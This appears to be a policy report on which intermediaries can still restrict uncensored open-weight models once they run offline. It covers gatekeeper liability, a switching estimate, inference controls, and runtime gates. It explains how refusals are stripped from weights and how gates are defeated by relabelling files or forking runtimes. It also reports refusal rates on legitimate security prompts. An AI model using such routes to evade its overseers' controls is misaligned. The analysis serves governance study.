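# Remaining control points once model weights leave the hubs

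## How a model runs offline and who still touches it

The developer of an open-weight AI model publishes its weights, the numbers that the model learns in training and that shape every answer it gives. Anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own computer. Meta, Google, OpenAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek have all released models this way. A hosted model such as ChatGPT stays on its developer's servers, where the developer can refuse a request or close a user's account. Nobody has that control over a copy downloaded to someone else's computer. In *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) stress that a developer cannot recall a model after releasing its weights. A licence can forbid certain uses, but they consider such terms hard to enforce and cite the alleged Chinese military use of Meta's models,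 which Meta's licence prohibited.

Other companies still stand between the model file and its use. Any intermediary that could prevent or hinder a use is a control point. Displacement is a problem for every possible control point, because blocked users may move to another copy, program or supplier of the same thing.

### Weights, copies and runtimes

"Open weight" and "open source" mean different things. Weights often carry custom terms, whereas open-source software usually comes under standard licences with broad rights to use, change and pass on the code, according to *Unlocking the Weights*, a briefing for companies by the law firm Cooley. To run, weights need a runtime, a program that loads them and produces output on the user's own machine. Willison (2026), in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*, credits one such runtime, llama.cpp, with making language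 models usable on consumer hardware. Georgi Gerganov released it in March 2023 with a note that it "was hacked in an evening".

Because llama.cpp is open source, anyone may fork it, which means copying the code and developing it independently. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) describes how members of r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for people who run models at home, complained about unstable tools, and one of them forked llama.cpp into KoboldCpp to get a more stable program.

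The other obstacle to running a model at home is its size. A model's size in bytes is roughly its number of weights times the bits stored per weight, divided by eight, so a model with 8 billion weights, or parameters, at 32 bits each takes about 32 gigabytes. A compressed, or quantized, copy stores each number less precisely. llama.cpp's *quantize*, the guide to the project's compression tool, lists Llama 3.1 8B at 32.1 gigabytes before compression and 4.9 after, at just under five bits per weight. The compressed copy loses some accuracy but runs faster. In the project's own benchmark, it generated about 72 tokens (word fragments) a second, against 29 for a 16-bit version. Such copies usually come in the GGUF format, described in Hugging Face's *GGUF* documentation, which puts the weights and the description a runtime needs to load them in a single file.

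Hubs are the large public sites where people share models, chiefly Hugging Face, and Civitai for image models. Redistributors make compressed copies of other people's models and publish them on the hubs. A registry is a catalogue from which a runtime, such as Ollama, fetches a model by name.

An uncensored model is one that somebody has changed so that it no longer refuses requests its developer trained it to refuse. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May and colleagues, 2026), a study from the company 10a Labs, found 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face. It distinguishes changing a model in this way from tampering with external filters. The distinction matters for guard models, which are separate models or filters that check another model's inputs or outputs. Removing refusals from the main model's weights leaves a guard model intact, and a user can also run the main model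 without the guard and leave the weights unchanged.

### One user, step by step

Suppose a person reads on r/LocalLLaMA that a certain uncensored 8-billion-parameter model writes good horror stories. Garcia and colleagues found that models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, which suit consumer graphics cards and laptops, made up 41% of the uncensored repositories they collected, more than any other size range. The forum is the first intermediary, but the person needs it only once, and a friend or chat group could serve the same purpose.

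The person then searches for the model, using a general search engine or the search box on Hugging Face. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, reports that Hugging Face did not proactively restrict the publication of such models and stepped in only when users reported them. The person needs the search engine only once, or not at all if the forum post included a link.

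A user can download the runtime from its maker or get the code from GitHub, and the Linux distribution Debian has its own package of llama.cpp. The runtime only has to be installed once. Ollama and LM Studio, another popular runtime, offer updates, but the installed version works without them.

The person then downloads the compressed copy, which is about five gigabytes. This one download depends on a hub or registry, the redistributor who made the copy, and the internet provider that carries it. The hub may not learn who the person is. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, notes that third-party copies on Hugging Face do not necessarily keep the original developer's login requirement. The file also does not have to come from a hub. LM Studio accepts models obtained elsewhere, which could include a copy from a friend's memory stick.

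The person runs the model on a home graphics card with enough memory for the file and some room for the conversation. The card is optional, because Ollama can also load a model entirely into the computer's ordinary memory and run it on the main processor, usually at lower speed. The card's maker was paid when the card was sold. Programs use the card through its driver, which works every time the model runs but is already on the machine. Ollama tells users that "we don't see your prompts or data when you run locally". If the runtime's maker had bundled a guard model, it would act on each request at this stage. It would be the only intermediary's product in the chain that could check every use offline, but it would run on a computer that the user controls.

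Finally the person disconnects from the internet, and the model keeps running. According to LM Studio's documentation page *Offline Operation*, the person can still chat with a model, ask questions about documents, and serve the model to other machines on the local network. The functions that stop all involve getting something new: searching for models, downloading them, downloading new runtimes, and checking for updates.

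### Why a single contact gives little leverage

A search engine can drop a result and a hub can delete a file, but neither affects a copy of the model that a user has already downloaded. Preventing the download is also difficult, because there are several sources and an intermediary would have to block all of them before the user downloads the model from one.

Venice.ai, by contrast, sells access to uncensored models on servers, charging $0.20 per million input tokens for one of them, according to Garcia and colleagues. Its customers depend on the company for every answer, and the company depends on its payment and hosting providers. Any of these parties could cut off a customer's access, no matter how long the customer has used the service. Someone who downloads the same underlying model and runs it at home avoids these dependencies.

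People rarely stop at one model, so their dependence on outside suppliers is rarely a one-time matter. Earlier research cited by Lee and colleagues found that users of open models moved on whenever a newer model beat the last. Newer models can need newer runtimes, and forum members complained that runtime updates broke their older model files. Each move brings the user back to a hub, a registry and a runtime maker. Ollama downloads its updates automatically on Mac and Windows and applies them when the user restarts the program, so its maker has a regular route to connected machines. Pressure on these intermediaries can therefore affect a user's next model even when it cannot affect the current one. Someone who wants the best available coding assistant will return within months, but a fraudster whose model already writes passable scam messages has no need to, so such pressure is less useful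 against that kind of fraud.

### Desktops, phones and rented servers

All of this assumes a desktop or laptop, whose owner can normally install programs from anywhere. Phones can also run small models through apps such as PocketPal, which members of r/LocalLLaMA welcomed warmly. But phone owners commonly get apps from the operating system maker's store, which can reject or remove a runtime. An app that works offline keeps working after installation, so they still depend on the store mostly for the initial install, but they have fewer ways around it than computer owners do.

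A company that rents out a server has a continuing relationship with the customer, because it supplies the machine and bills for it every hour. *Silent Brothers*, a study by the security firm SentinelOne's research arm, SentinelLABS, and the scanning company Censys, notes that cloud providers can disable a machine, revoke its credentials or block its traffic, but that in homes and on small rented servers "these levers often do not exist". Over 293 days the researchers found 175,108 computers running Ollama that were open to the internet, a little over 30% of them in China, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. Large cloud companies hosted 32% of the computers, and another 32% were on home or telecom networks. The researchers could not classify the network for between 16% and 19%, depending on the method.

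Even that scan misses the person in the example. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, so the scan could detect only computers whose owners had changed that setting. Its figures can't be used to estimate how many people run models privately.

Uncensored models seem to have been much harder to find on hosted services than as downloads. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among 529 on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one connection. But Venice.ai's catalogue shows that there is a market for hosted access.

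### What people use local models for

Privacy is the most ordinary reason to run a model locally, and it does not require an uncensored one. *Can AI interview?* (2026) compares interviews led by AI with interviews led by people. The researchers built their own system to keep confidential conversations on servers they controlled, to comply more easily with European data protection law, and to have a model that would not change or disappear before others could repeat the study. One member of r/LocalLLaMA needed local processing to protect patients in therapy. Another cited cost, putting the electricity for processing 8 billion tokens at home at $20, compared with $400 from the cheapest online provider.

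Running a model locally solves only part of the privacy problem. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) examines what happens to a prompt after it reaches the software, and distinguishes leaks through an exposed connection from text that remains in memory or that an application saves.

There is a separate case for fewer refusals, and some of the best evidence for it comes from security work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,390 prompts from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of these legitimate requests, and 34.3% of those about analysing malware. They refused 21.8% of prompts that stated the user's authorisation, against 11.6% of those that did not. Newer models may behave differently. The one open-weight model in the test, Llama 3.3 with its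 safety training in place, refused 6.6%, so a defender could often have avoided a refusal by switching to an ordinary open model. A counterterrorism researcher told NPR that police might also use a modified model to simulate attacks (Michigan Public, *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*).

Members of r/LocalLLaMA also use uncensored models for fiction, including horror stories and erotic role-play, and object to what they see as paternalism in commercial filters.

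Uncensored models also have harmful uses. Lin and colleagues found 52 web applications built on them, offering services that ranged from erotic role-play, some of it involving children, to help with hacking and malicious code. These were online services with operators and often paying customers, so they are weak evidence of what individuals do offline, where the evidence is mostly anecdotal. The NPR report describes a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an uncensored model, and a cybercrime forum where one user wanted to make scam calls and another recommended a tool for removing refusals. Image models tend to be far smaller than language models, so people more typically run them locally. Sokhansanj notes that people routinely use them for fraudulent deepfakes and pornography, and a sexual image of a real person can be both.

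Nobody knows what share of this use is malicious. The closest thing to a count comes from Garcia and colleagues, who examined 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend uncensored models. They classed 25% as explicitly malicious and 75% as ambiguous, meaning that the same functions could serve malicious or legitimate purposes. An AI model did the sorting, and the team did not check its accuracy against human judgments. Published code is also a poor guide to what people do in private. Still, the large ambiguous share suggests that an intermediary that sees a runtime or a model file can seldom tell a novelist from a blackmailer, so any action it takes against blackmailers will also affect novelists, interviewers and therapists.

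Six groups of intermediaries could still act once the weights have left the hub. Runtime makers write the program that every local user needs, and app stores decide whether phone owners can easily get it. Search engines affect whether a newcomer finds the model or the tools. Payment and hosting companies matter wherever someone sells access or rents a machine, though the person in the example paid neither of them for the model. Suppliers of guard models could place a check inside the runtime itself. Hardware vendors make the card and its driver, and the model would usually run more slowly without them.

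## When pressure on an intermediary can work in theory

An accountant who neither planned nor profited from a client's fraud can sometimes stop it by refusing to approve the books. Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) uses the term gatekeeper liability for rules that penalise private parties who could have disrupted someone else's misconduct by withholding their cooperation.

*A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) quotes Kraakman's four conditions for imposing duties on gatekeepers. First, the misconduct must be serious and impossible to deter with practicable penalties on the wrongdoers. Second, private parties must have too little incentive to act as gatekeepers on their own. Third, gatekeepers must be able and willing to prevent the misconduct reliably, "regardless of the preferences and market alternatives of wrongdoers". Fourth, legal rules must be able to induce gatekeepers to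 detect the misconduct at reasonable cost. Kraakman also considered the harm to innocent third parties, since new duties can damage a gatekeeper's dealings with them.

The condition about market alternatives is the hardest to meet for local AI. A company that needs audited accounts has to find an auditor, and if every auditor has the same duty, switching gains it little. But if one hub refuses someone a model, they can get an identical file from another hub or from a friend, who needs no licence or skill to supply it.

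Kraakman also distinguished gatekeepers by what they do. Whistleblowers report misconduct to the authorities, bouncers turn people away on simple grounds, and chaperones watch and influence a client over a long relationship. A hub that deletes a model after a complaint is a bouncer. Venice.ai could be a chaperone because its servers process every request, but the maker of a runtime that sends no prompts back cannot be one.

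### Zittrain's points of control

In *Internet Points of Control*, Zittrain (2003) considered five points where a government might stop illegal material sent over the internet: the source, the source's internet provider, the networks in the middle, the recipient's internet provider, and the recipient's computer. The source is the most clearly responsible party, but it may be anonymous, abroad or one of thousands. Its provider is easier to find, but pressure on the provider can push the activity to more obscure hosts that are still one click away. Filters on the recipient's computer work only if the owner agrees or is compelled to install them.

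The remaining option was the recipient's internet provider, which is local, has assets a court can reach, and belongs to a concentrated industry. In 2000 the ten largest American providers took more than 66% of the market's revenue. Pennsylvania passed a law in 2002 that gave providers five business days to block child pornography after a notice from the state's attorney general. WorldCom, a large provider, refused informal requests and then complied with a court order. It said it could not separate its Pennsylvania customers from the others, so it blocked the sites for all its customers. One target was a page on a Spanish host, terra.es. Blocking its IP address would also have cut off unrelated users' pages, so WorldCom got the host to remove the page instead.

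Zittrain thought that filtering by the recipient's provider could work if governments documented every block and left it open to challenge. In 2004, a federal court struck down a law that required providers to block child pornography. According to the Berkman Center's *ISPs Not Liable for Failing to Block Pornography, Rules Court*, providers had blocked more than 1 million lawful sites because of 400 offending ones. The legal news service Out-Law reported that the judge found "little evidence" that the law had reduced the production of child pornography.

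For a model that runs offline, four of the five stages matter only while the file is in transit. The fifth is the user's own computer, where the runtime operates, and Zittrain discusses it in the 2006 article. Grokster, a company that made file-sharing software, lost in the US Supreme Court in 2005 and closed, but copies already on people's computers kept working. Users could no longer send friends to Grokster's website for the program, but nearly identical software was available elsewhere. The same would presumably happen if a runtime maker closed.

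Zittrain expected software makers to come under pressure next, because automatic updates let them change or disable a program after the user has installed it. Ollama's maker would be able to do this through its updates. Zittrain opposed using updates this way, partly because the power would outlast the panic that prompted it, and warned that consumers might move away from self-updating software once they saw the results. A runtime maker that removed functions through an update might therefore reach many users at first, but far fewer if it tried again.

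### A simple estimate

Suppose that 100 people want to use a certain uncensored model and one channel, such as a hub, stops supplying it. Some of them already have a working copy, which the hub cannot take back. Call the share of people with a working copy *h*. Of the rest, a share *c* relies on the channel, and the others get their models elsewhere. When the channel closes, a share *d* of those who relied on it switches to another route. The people who end up without the model are those who had no copy, relied on the channel and did not switch:

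reduction in use = (1 − h) × c × (1 − d)

This example uses h = 0.5, c = 0.8 and d = 0.7, which are illustrative values because nobody has measured them for local models. Fifty of the 100 people already have the model. Of the other 50, 40 rely on the hub, and 28 of those 40 find the model elsewhere. The remaining 12 go without, so use falls by 12%. The hub's records would show a loss of 40 downloads, more than three times the real effect.

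| Change to the example | h | c | d | Reduction in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 12% |
| Everyone without a copy relies on the channel | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 | 15% |
| The channel acts before anyone has a copy | 0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 24% |
| Few people switch | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 28% |
| Nearly everyone switches | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 2% |

Even a perfect block could not cut use by more than half in the original example, because half the people already have the file. Raising coverage from 80% to 100% adds only three percentage points to the reduction, while making it harder to switch more than doubles it. The last row may describe the people a regulator worries about most. Someone planning a fraud has more reason to keep looking than someone who is briefly curious, so an average fall of 12% could come almost entirely from curious people giving up.

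The switching share also depends on what other intermediaries do. If the 28 people who switched all went to a second hub, and that hub also removed the model, another 8 would give up at the same switching rate, bringing the total reduction to about 20%. The second removal would probably have a smaller effect, because the people who give up easily would already have given up after the first.

The first term changes when people come back for newer models. An old copy doesn't help someone who wants a newer model, so that person counts here as having no copy. If 60% of the holders come back for a newer model, h falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and the reduction rises to 19%. If all of them come back, the reduction reaches 24%. These figures cover only use of the newer model.

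Repeated dependence helps a gatekeeper most when the alternatives are unreliable or need fresh effort each time. Suppose everyone needs a new model three times, the channel refuses each time, and anyone who fails once gives up. If people choose their source afresh in every round, 76% of those remaining get through each one, and only 44% of the original group still have the latest model after the third, a reduction of 56%. But a person who has found another hub will probably go back to it. If everyone who switched stays with the new source, nobody else fails in the second and third rounds, and the reduction stays at 24%.

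### Technical controls need a cooperative operator

All of this concerns the supply of models. An intermediary might do better with a control that acts each time a model runs. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) catalogues twenty mechanisms for governing inference, the running of a trained model. Six monitor inference, for example by counting the tokens in each request or tracing the request to an account. Seven verify claims about it, such as which model produced an output. The other seven enforce limits through output filters, rate limits, access licences or customer suspensions.

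Ansari rated each mechanism on a four-point readiness scale. "Currently deployable" means a major provider already has the underlying technology in commercial use. "Near-term" mechanisms need two to three years of integration or scaling, those that "require R&D" need five to ten, and "speculative" ones exist only as academic ideas. Ansari rated fifteen of the twenty as deployable, two as near-term, two as requiring R&D and one as speculative. A second rater checked seven of them, agreed on five, and rated the other two one step less ready.

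The evidence for these ratings came from four sellers of hosted AI: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Ansari then assessed whom each mechanism would stop, using three levels of capability for each of four roles: the developer who trains the model, the deployer who runs it, the user who sends requests, and the fine-tuner who alters it. Thirteen of the twenty mechanisms were adequate against a user with few resources, six against a moderately capable user, and three against a user with a state's resources. Against a deployer with a state's resources, none was adequate and seventeen were inadequate, mostly because such a deployer can run the model on its own machines, outside the platform that applies the controls.

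Readiness depends on a cooperative deployer, one that reports honestly and leaves the filters on. Thirteen mechanisms may be adequate against an unskilled user of someone else's service, but a person running a model on a home computer is both user and deployer, and can change the rate limit themselves. Running a frontier model outside every platform may take a state's resources, while running a small one only requires installing Ollama.

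Ansari doesn't rate local use separately and treats it as a gap in coverage, noting that a model on an unsupervised consumer machine has "no shared monitoring substrate at all". Ansari finds that retraining a model defeats protections inside its weights, while a separate moderation filter or an account suspension can survive unless the adversary also controls the platform, as an adversary running the model at home does. For such machines, Ansari falls back on hardware controls, most of which would have to be built into chips. The analysis does not cover app stores, search engines or payment companies, so it does not rule out pressure on the supply of models and tools.

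### The case for a ban

*US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that the United States should ban open-weight models that fail a safety assessment, and could enforce the ban. People would need a platform such as Hugging Face to get the weights, or a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft to run them, and US law applies to all of these. Any remaining distribution would go underground, where ordinary companies would find it as unattractive as anything else on the dark web. MacCarthy compares this to bans on guns and child pornography, which governments enforce even though some people break them.

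This is wrong for small models, which people can get and run without either, but much more plausible for the largest ones. Compressed as tightly as the five-gigabyte file in the earlier example, a model with a trillion weights would still take about 600 gigabytes, far more than a home graphics card can hold. Most people who wanted such a model would have to rent machines, which a cloud company can withdraw at any time. Ordinary businesses also have lawyers, auditors and customers, and few would download a banned model from an anonymous source to save some money. In the estimate, their c is high and their d is low.

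The argument is weaker on copies that people already hold. A pre-release review can keep h at zero, but only if the developer waits for the result, and a foreign developer may not. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who says that published weights spread around the world "in minutes" and that a US ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. MacCarthy responds by proposing cooperation with other governments, above all China's, and so concedes that American intermediaries would not be enough. The comparison with child pornography also involves a different tool, the criminal ban on possession, which threatens the person who has the file as well as whoever supplied it. A ban that applied only to suppliers would not threaten people who hold the weights.

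### The case that restriction hides use

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, predicts nearly the opposite. If governments restrict open models and offer no supervised alternative, people will turn to informal channels, foreign cloud services and providers outside Western regulation. Activity would move from places that somebody can at least partly audit to places where hardly anyone can. Gomes expects less of this if governments that restrict models also offer monitored cloud services and subsidised access, because more people would have a reason to stay. Gomes would prefer to keep weights open and put safeguards in the hardware.

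The evidence for this is indirect. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, until the US Department of Justice broke it up. Some buyers therefore evaded export controls, but we would also need to know how many gave up. Gomes also cites a survey by the research firm Gartner in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Those employees were getting round their employers' rules, often perhaps by opening a website, so the figure is weak evidence about downloaded models. Neither source gives a value for d. Researchers have measured switching in piracy, spam and console emulators, which provide better evidence.

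Gomes's point about visibility is stronger, but it depends on what people were using before. In the worked example, the 28 people who switch move from a hub that could count their downloads to places that may not. The loss would be much greater if they had been using a monitored hosted service, which could also have seen their requests. Nobody could see what a home user typed even before the switch, so moving that user from a hub to a private file exchange hides little more than one download. Driving people off hosted services and onto their own computers is therefore a worse mistake than driving them off hubs.

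MacCarthy and Gomes are mostly talking about different people. A ban could keep nearly every bank and hospital away from a model while barely affecting a criminal group, so its success would depend on who was going to cause the harm. In *Responsibility follows control*, on dri.es, the founder of the open-source publishing system Drupal argues that before blocking a release, governments should have clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier and that the block would meaningfully reduce the danger, without merely shifting access to another country or channel. A regulator would need at least a rough idea of d to show that the block would reduce the danger.

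### Five criteria for each intermediary

Kraakman's conditions and the estimate together give five criteria for judging any of the six groups.

**Coverage** is the share of people who still need something from the intermediary, which combines c with the share who have no working copy. A large market share can overstate coverage. Hubs host most of the models, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that use restrictions on an original model do not reliably survive when somebody uploads a modified version. A hub that enforces the original's terms may therefore miss many modified versions.

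**Ability to detect** depends on whether the intermediary is looking for a model or a use. A hub or search engine may recognise an uncensored model from its name or description, but recognising a harmful use requires seeing the request, which few intermediaries do. Models also become harder to recognise as people repeatedly modify and republish them, often in different countries.

**Willingness** to act depends on law and money. WorldCom refused polite requests but acted on a court order. According to Zittrain, American courts and legislators mostly imposed duties on companies that already monitored for their own purposes or could easily do so. Napster, for example, ran a central directory of its users' files. Some intermediaries have reason to resist. Nvidia helped lead a campaign in defence of open models in 2026, and MacCarthy partly credits the campaign for open models' apparent exclusion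 from the US government's voluntary safety reviews.

**Ease of switching** is d. It covers whether another route exists and how much time, skill and risk that route involves. It should be judged separately for casual and determined users wherever the evidence allows.

**Harm to lawful users** is what Kraakman calls a cost to third parties, and it grows as the tool becomes less selective. By 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, according to Gomes. An internet provider that blocked the whole site to stop the few thousand original uncensored models on it would repeat Pennsylvania's mistake on a larger scale. Disabling a runtime would be even less selective, because it would stop every model the program loads.

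## What the code and licences of inference runtimes allow

A runtime maker could try to block uncensored models by adding a gate, which is code that refuses to load certain models and loads the rest. Unlike a hub's deletion of a file, a gate could affect people who already have a copy, once they installed a version of the runtime that contained it. Its effect would depend on whether a runtime can detect that a model is uncensored, and on how easily somebody else could publish a version without the gate.

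### One engine under many programs

Many programs for running language models at home are built on llama.cpp, which uses a library called ggml for the arithmetic. Programs such as Ollama and LM Studio add an easier interface. Ollama's project page lists llama.cpp as its supported backend. The README of llama.cpp lists 35 programs with a user interface that depend on it, along with their licences. Ollama and the phone app PocketPal use the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the code as long as they keep the copyright notice. KoboldCpp uses the AGPL, under which anyone who passes on a changed version must also share its source code. The list marks only three of the 35 as proprietary, including LM Studio. Its maker can build a closed product on llama.cpp because llama.cpp has the MIT licence.

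All these programs can use the same model files. llama.cpp loads only GGUF files, and its developers supply scripts to convert other formats. A model downloaded for LM Studio will generally also work in KoboldCpp. llama.cpp's README links to a tool that fetches models from Ollama's registry for direct use in llama.cpp. If LM Studio alone added a gate, its users could switch to another program and keep their models, so *d* in the earlier estimate would be close to 1. A gate in llama.cpp would cover far more people, because the programs built on it would get the gate when they next updated the engine, unless their developers removed it.

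LM Studio's maker has the strongest legal control over its users. In the terms for its desktop app, LM Studio (2026) forbids them to modify or reverse-engineer the program and reserves the right to remove features or discontinue it. The company can also end the agreement by giving notice, after which the user must erase every copy. Users must ensure that their inputs comply with an "Authorized Use Policy", and the company may investigate breaches but has no duty to. An agreement between the user and the model's provider governs third-party models.

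Ollama's *Terms of Service* (2026) require lawful use and forbid users to "transmit harmful, offensive, or illegal content", but they don't ban any specific model. Ollama can suspend anyone's access for any reason with notice, and it removes material that infringes copyright. These powers matter for its registry and hosted models, but much less for the program on a user's computer, whose source code anyone can take under the MIT licence. Neither company's terms give it a way to detect a breach on an offline machine.

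### What a gate could check

The narrowest gate would compare each file with a blocklist of fingerprints. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a program calculates from every byte of a file, so identical files have the same fingerprint and changing a single byte produces a different one. The gate would catch exact copies of a listed file under any filename and would almost never refuse a lawful model by mistake.

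A blocklist of file fingerprints would miss a copy that somebody had compressed differently, because compression changes the stored numbers. llama.cpp supports anything from 1.5 to 8 bits per weight, so one uncensored model can easily exist as ten different files, each of which would need its own entry. The blocklist would also go out of date on any machine that stopped receiving updates. For ordinary users, the check would mostly mean slower loading, probably by a few seconds for a five-gigabyte model. GGUF was designed to load models quickly, but the runtime would have to read the whole file first to compute its fingerprint. It could save the result and skip the check next time.

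A gate could also read the labels inside the file. The GGUF specification from ggml requires every file to include the model's architecture, or general design, such as Llama or Falcon. The name, author, licence, parent model and search tags are optional, and whoever makes the file fills them in. A gate that refused files with "uncensored" in the name or tags would catch new models as well as known ones, however their makers had compressed them. Those makers now have a reason to label their models honestly, because the label helps users find them. They would lose that reason if the label stopped the file from loading, and they could easily change the fields with Hugging Face's online editor.

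This gate would make more mistakes than a blocklist. It might refuse a small classifier trained to spot uncensored output and named for that task. The specification also recommends recording a model's parents so that people can trace where it came from, but the gate would give some makers a reason to leave those fields blank.

Under a much stricter gate, the runtime would load only files with a valid digital signature. The developer would sign a file with a secret key, and the runtime would use the matching public key to check that nobody had changed the file since. This would stop every altered version of a signed model, including versions not yet catalogued. GGUF has no standard field for signatures, but its specification allows communities to add their own fields, and widely used ones may become standard.

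The hard part would be deciding whose signatures count. If only the original developers could sign, the gate would block the redistributors' compressed copies that most home users rely on, as well as a model that a hospital had adapted for its own records. If anyone could sign, the maker of an uncensored model could too. Some authority would have to approve redistributors and check their work, on a hub that now hosts more than 3 million models (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*).

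Optional signatures would be easier to justify, because ordinary users have their own reason to want them. In *GGUF Format*, professor-moody notes that the security group Cisco Talos found memory flaws in how llama.cpp handles GGUF files, rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity. A malicious file could exploit such a flaw, so it helps to know who made the file. Ordinary users would probably leave a signature check switched on, but someone who has deliberately downloaded an uncensored model gains nothing from a check that refuses to load it.

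The runtime could instead show a warning and then load the model. It would still have to recognise the file by its fingerprint or labels, but a user warned by mistake would only have to click to continue. A warning might help a parent who had unknowingly picked an altered model for a child's homework. It would have little effect on people who wanted an uncensored model.

Finally, llama.cpp's maintainers could drop support for a model architecture. The program needs specific code to run each architecture, so relabelling or recompressing a file would not get around the removal. The maintainers have removed support for formats before, and the GGUF specification marks several old compression types as removed, though for technical reasons. But a model usually keeps its architecture after somebody strips out its refusals, so dropping Llama 3, for instance, would block the uncensored versions along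 with Meta's original and all the harmless models built from it.

Declining to add a new architecture would be more effective than dropping an old one, because users could not fall back on an earlier version of the program. They would still not have to wait for the maintainers, though. In a September 2026 discussion on Hacker News, a programmers' forum, one person described running the model GLM 5.3 Flash on a contributor's proposed code that the maintainers had not yet accepted. The specification also raises the possibility of storing a description of a model's calculations in the file itself. A runtime could then run architectures it had no code for, and its maintainers would lose much of their power to block new ones.

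### Gates that users ask for

None of these repositories, specifications or terms records a runtime refusing to load a model on safety grounds. A maintainer might have announced a refusal elsewhere, so this is only weak evidence that it has never happened.

Runtime makers have built gates for other purposes, though. Ollama offers some models that run on its own servers, and users who want everything to stay local can block them by changing one setting. Ollama's developers used ordinary programming to add checks to the main menu and to the commands that launch other programs, and to filter cloud models out of saved configurations. They know which models to block because Ollama runs the cloud models itself, and the people who use the setting have chosen it. With a gate against uncensored models, developers would not already know which models to block, and users would not have chosen the restriction.

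Employers want gates too. LM Studio includes "model gating" in its Enterprise plan, and the makers of Msty, another program for local and hosted models, advertise "Model Whitelisting & Control" to companies. An employer can approve a few models and refuse all the others, so it doesn't need to recognise uncensored ones. It can also stop staff from installing a different runtime on a work computer. This is probably the most dependable gate available, but the employer controls it, and it doesn't cover home computers. LM Studio also no longer requires a separate commercial licence for use at work, so a team can install the free version instead of buying the Enterprise plan.

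### What a licence can forbid

A maintainer could try to stop people removing a gate by changing the licence, but the program would then no longer count as open source. Under the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)*, a licence must not discriminate against people or groups, or restrict the program's use in any field. It may warn people about export laws but may not make those restrictions its own terms. The Open Source Initiative also says that a programmer cannot stop "evil people" from using an open source program.

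These rules apply to the licence and don't stop a maintainer from putting a gate in the code. llama.cpp could ship with a blocklist and remain open source, but its maintainers could not use an open-source licence to forbid someone from deleting the blocklist and publishing the result. The MIT licence also allows that person to sell the modified version. The AGPL is stricter about sharing source code, but it too allows people to change the program and pass it on.

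Some programmers reject the rule about fields of use. *Civil Software Licenses* proposes licences that would in effect shut out the defence industry, and disputes the Open Source Initiative's reasoning. It accepts that these licences probably do not qualify as open source and calls them "civil open source" instead. llama.cpp's maintainers could adopt a similar licence for future versions that forbids the use of uncensored models. But everyone who already has the code would keep their rights to the earlier versions, which would be the obvious starting point for a fork. Like the licences on models, the new terms would mostly restrain businesses.

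LM Studio is different because nobody may lawfully fork it. If its maker added a gate, a user who removed it would be breaking the licence agreement, and removing it would be harder without the source code. A gate is therefore easiest to keep intact in a proprietary runtime, but users can avoid it by opening the same model file in an open-source program.

### What a fork costs

Maintaining a runtime is a lot of work. The llama.cpp README lists 17 hardware backends, the code that lets the program run on different processors, including chips from Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Intel and Huawei. New model designs arrive constantly. On Hacker News, one user described thousands of contributors proposing hundreds of changes a week, and a contributor said a change of theirs was reviewed twice and accepted within 42 minutes. These are anonymous impressions, but a small team would struggle to keep up that pace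 alone.

The official project also gets information early. Xuan-Son Nguyen, one of its maintainers, wrote in a Hugging Face article (2026) that developers work with the team under confidentiality agreements before releasing a model. llama.cpp's support for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, came partly from a collaboration with Nvidia. A fork that existed to run uncensored models would probably not get this early access, so its users might wait days or weeks for support for each new design. Its maintainers would also have to copy over every fix for security flaws like those that Cisco Talos found, and a neglected fork would leave its users exposed to malicious files.

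But a fork does not have to do all this itself. If the only objection to llama.cpp were a gate, a programmer could copy each new release, delete the gate and publish the rest unchanged. The fork would still get the official team's hardware code, security fixes and support for new models. The maintainers could scatter the gate through the program to make it harder to remove, but that would also create work for their own contributors, and everyone could still read the code. KoboldCpp began as a fork of llama.cpp and still depends on it, so it has never had to replace the whole project.

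A fork takes this much work only if it can't copy from the original, either because the original's code is now closed or because its maintainers have refused to support a design at all. Even then, the work may be getting easier. llama.cpp's maintainers began to accept AI-written code in the summer of 2026, according to the contributor on Hacker News, and another user argued that capable coding agents make it easier to move between software and hardware platforms. An agent that can write a missing backend would help a fork at least as much as it would help the official project, which already has plenty of contributors.

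Many users don't need a fork, because an old version of the runtime will keep running the models it already supports. llama.cpp requires no outside software libraries, so it could be years before a new operating system or graphics card causes problems for an old version. Security fixes matter less to someone who keeps using one trusted file on an offline computer. A gate in next year's version would therefore mainly affect people who want new models, and they are also the most likely to look for a fork that runs them.

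### The move to Hugging Face

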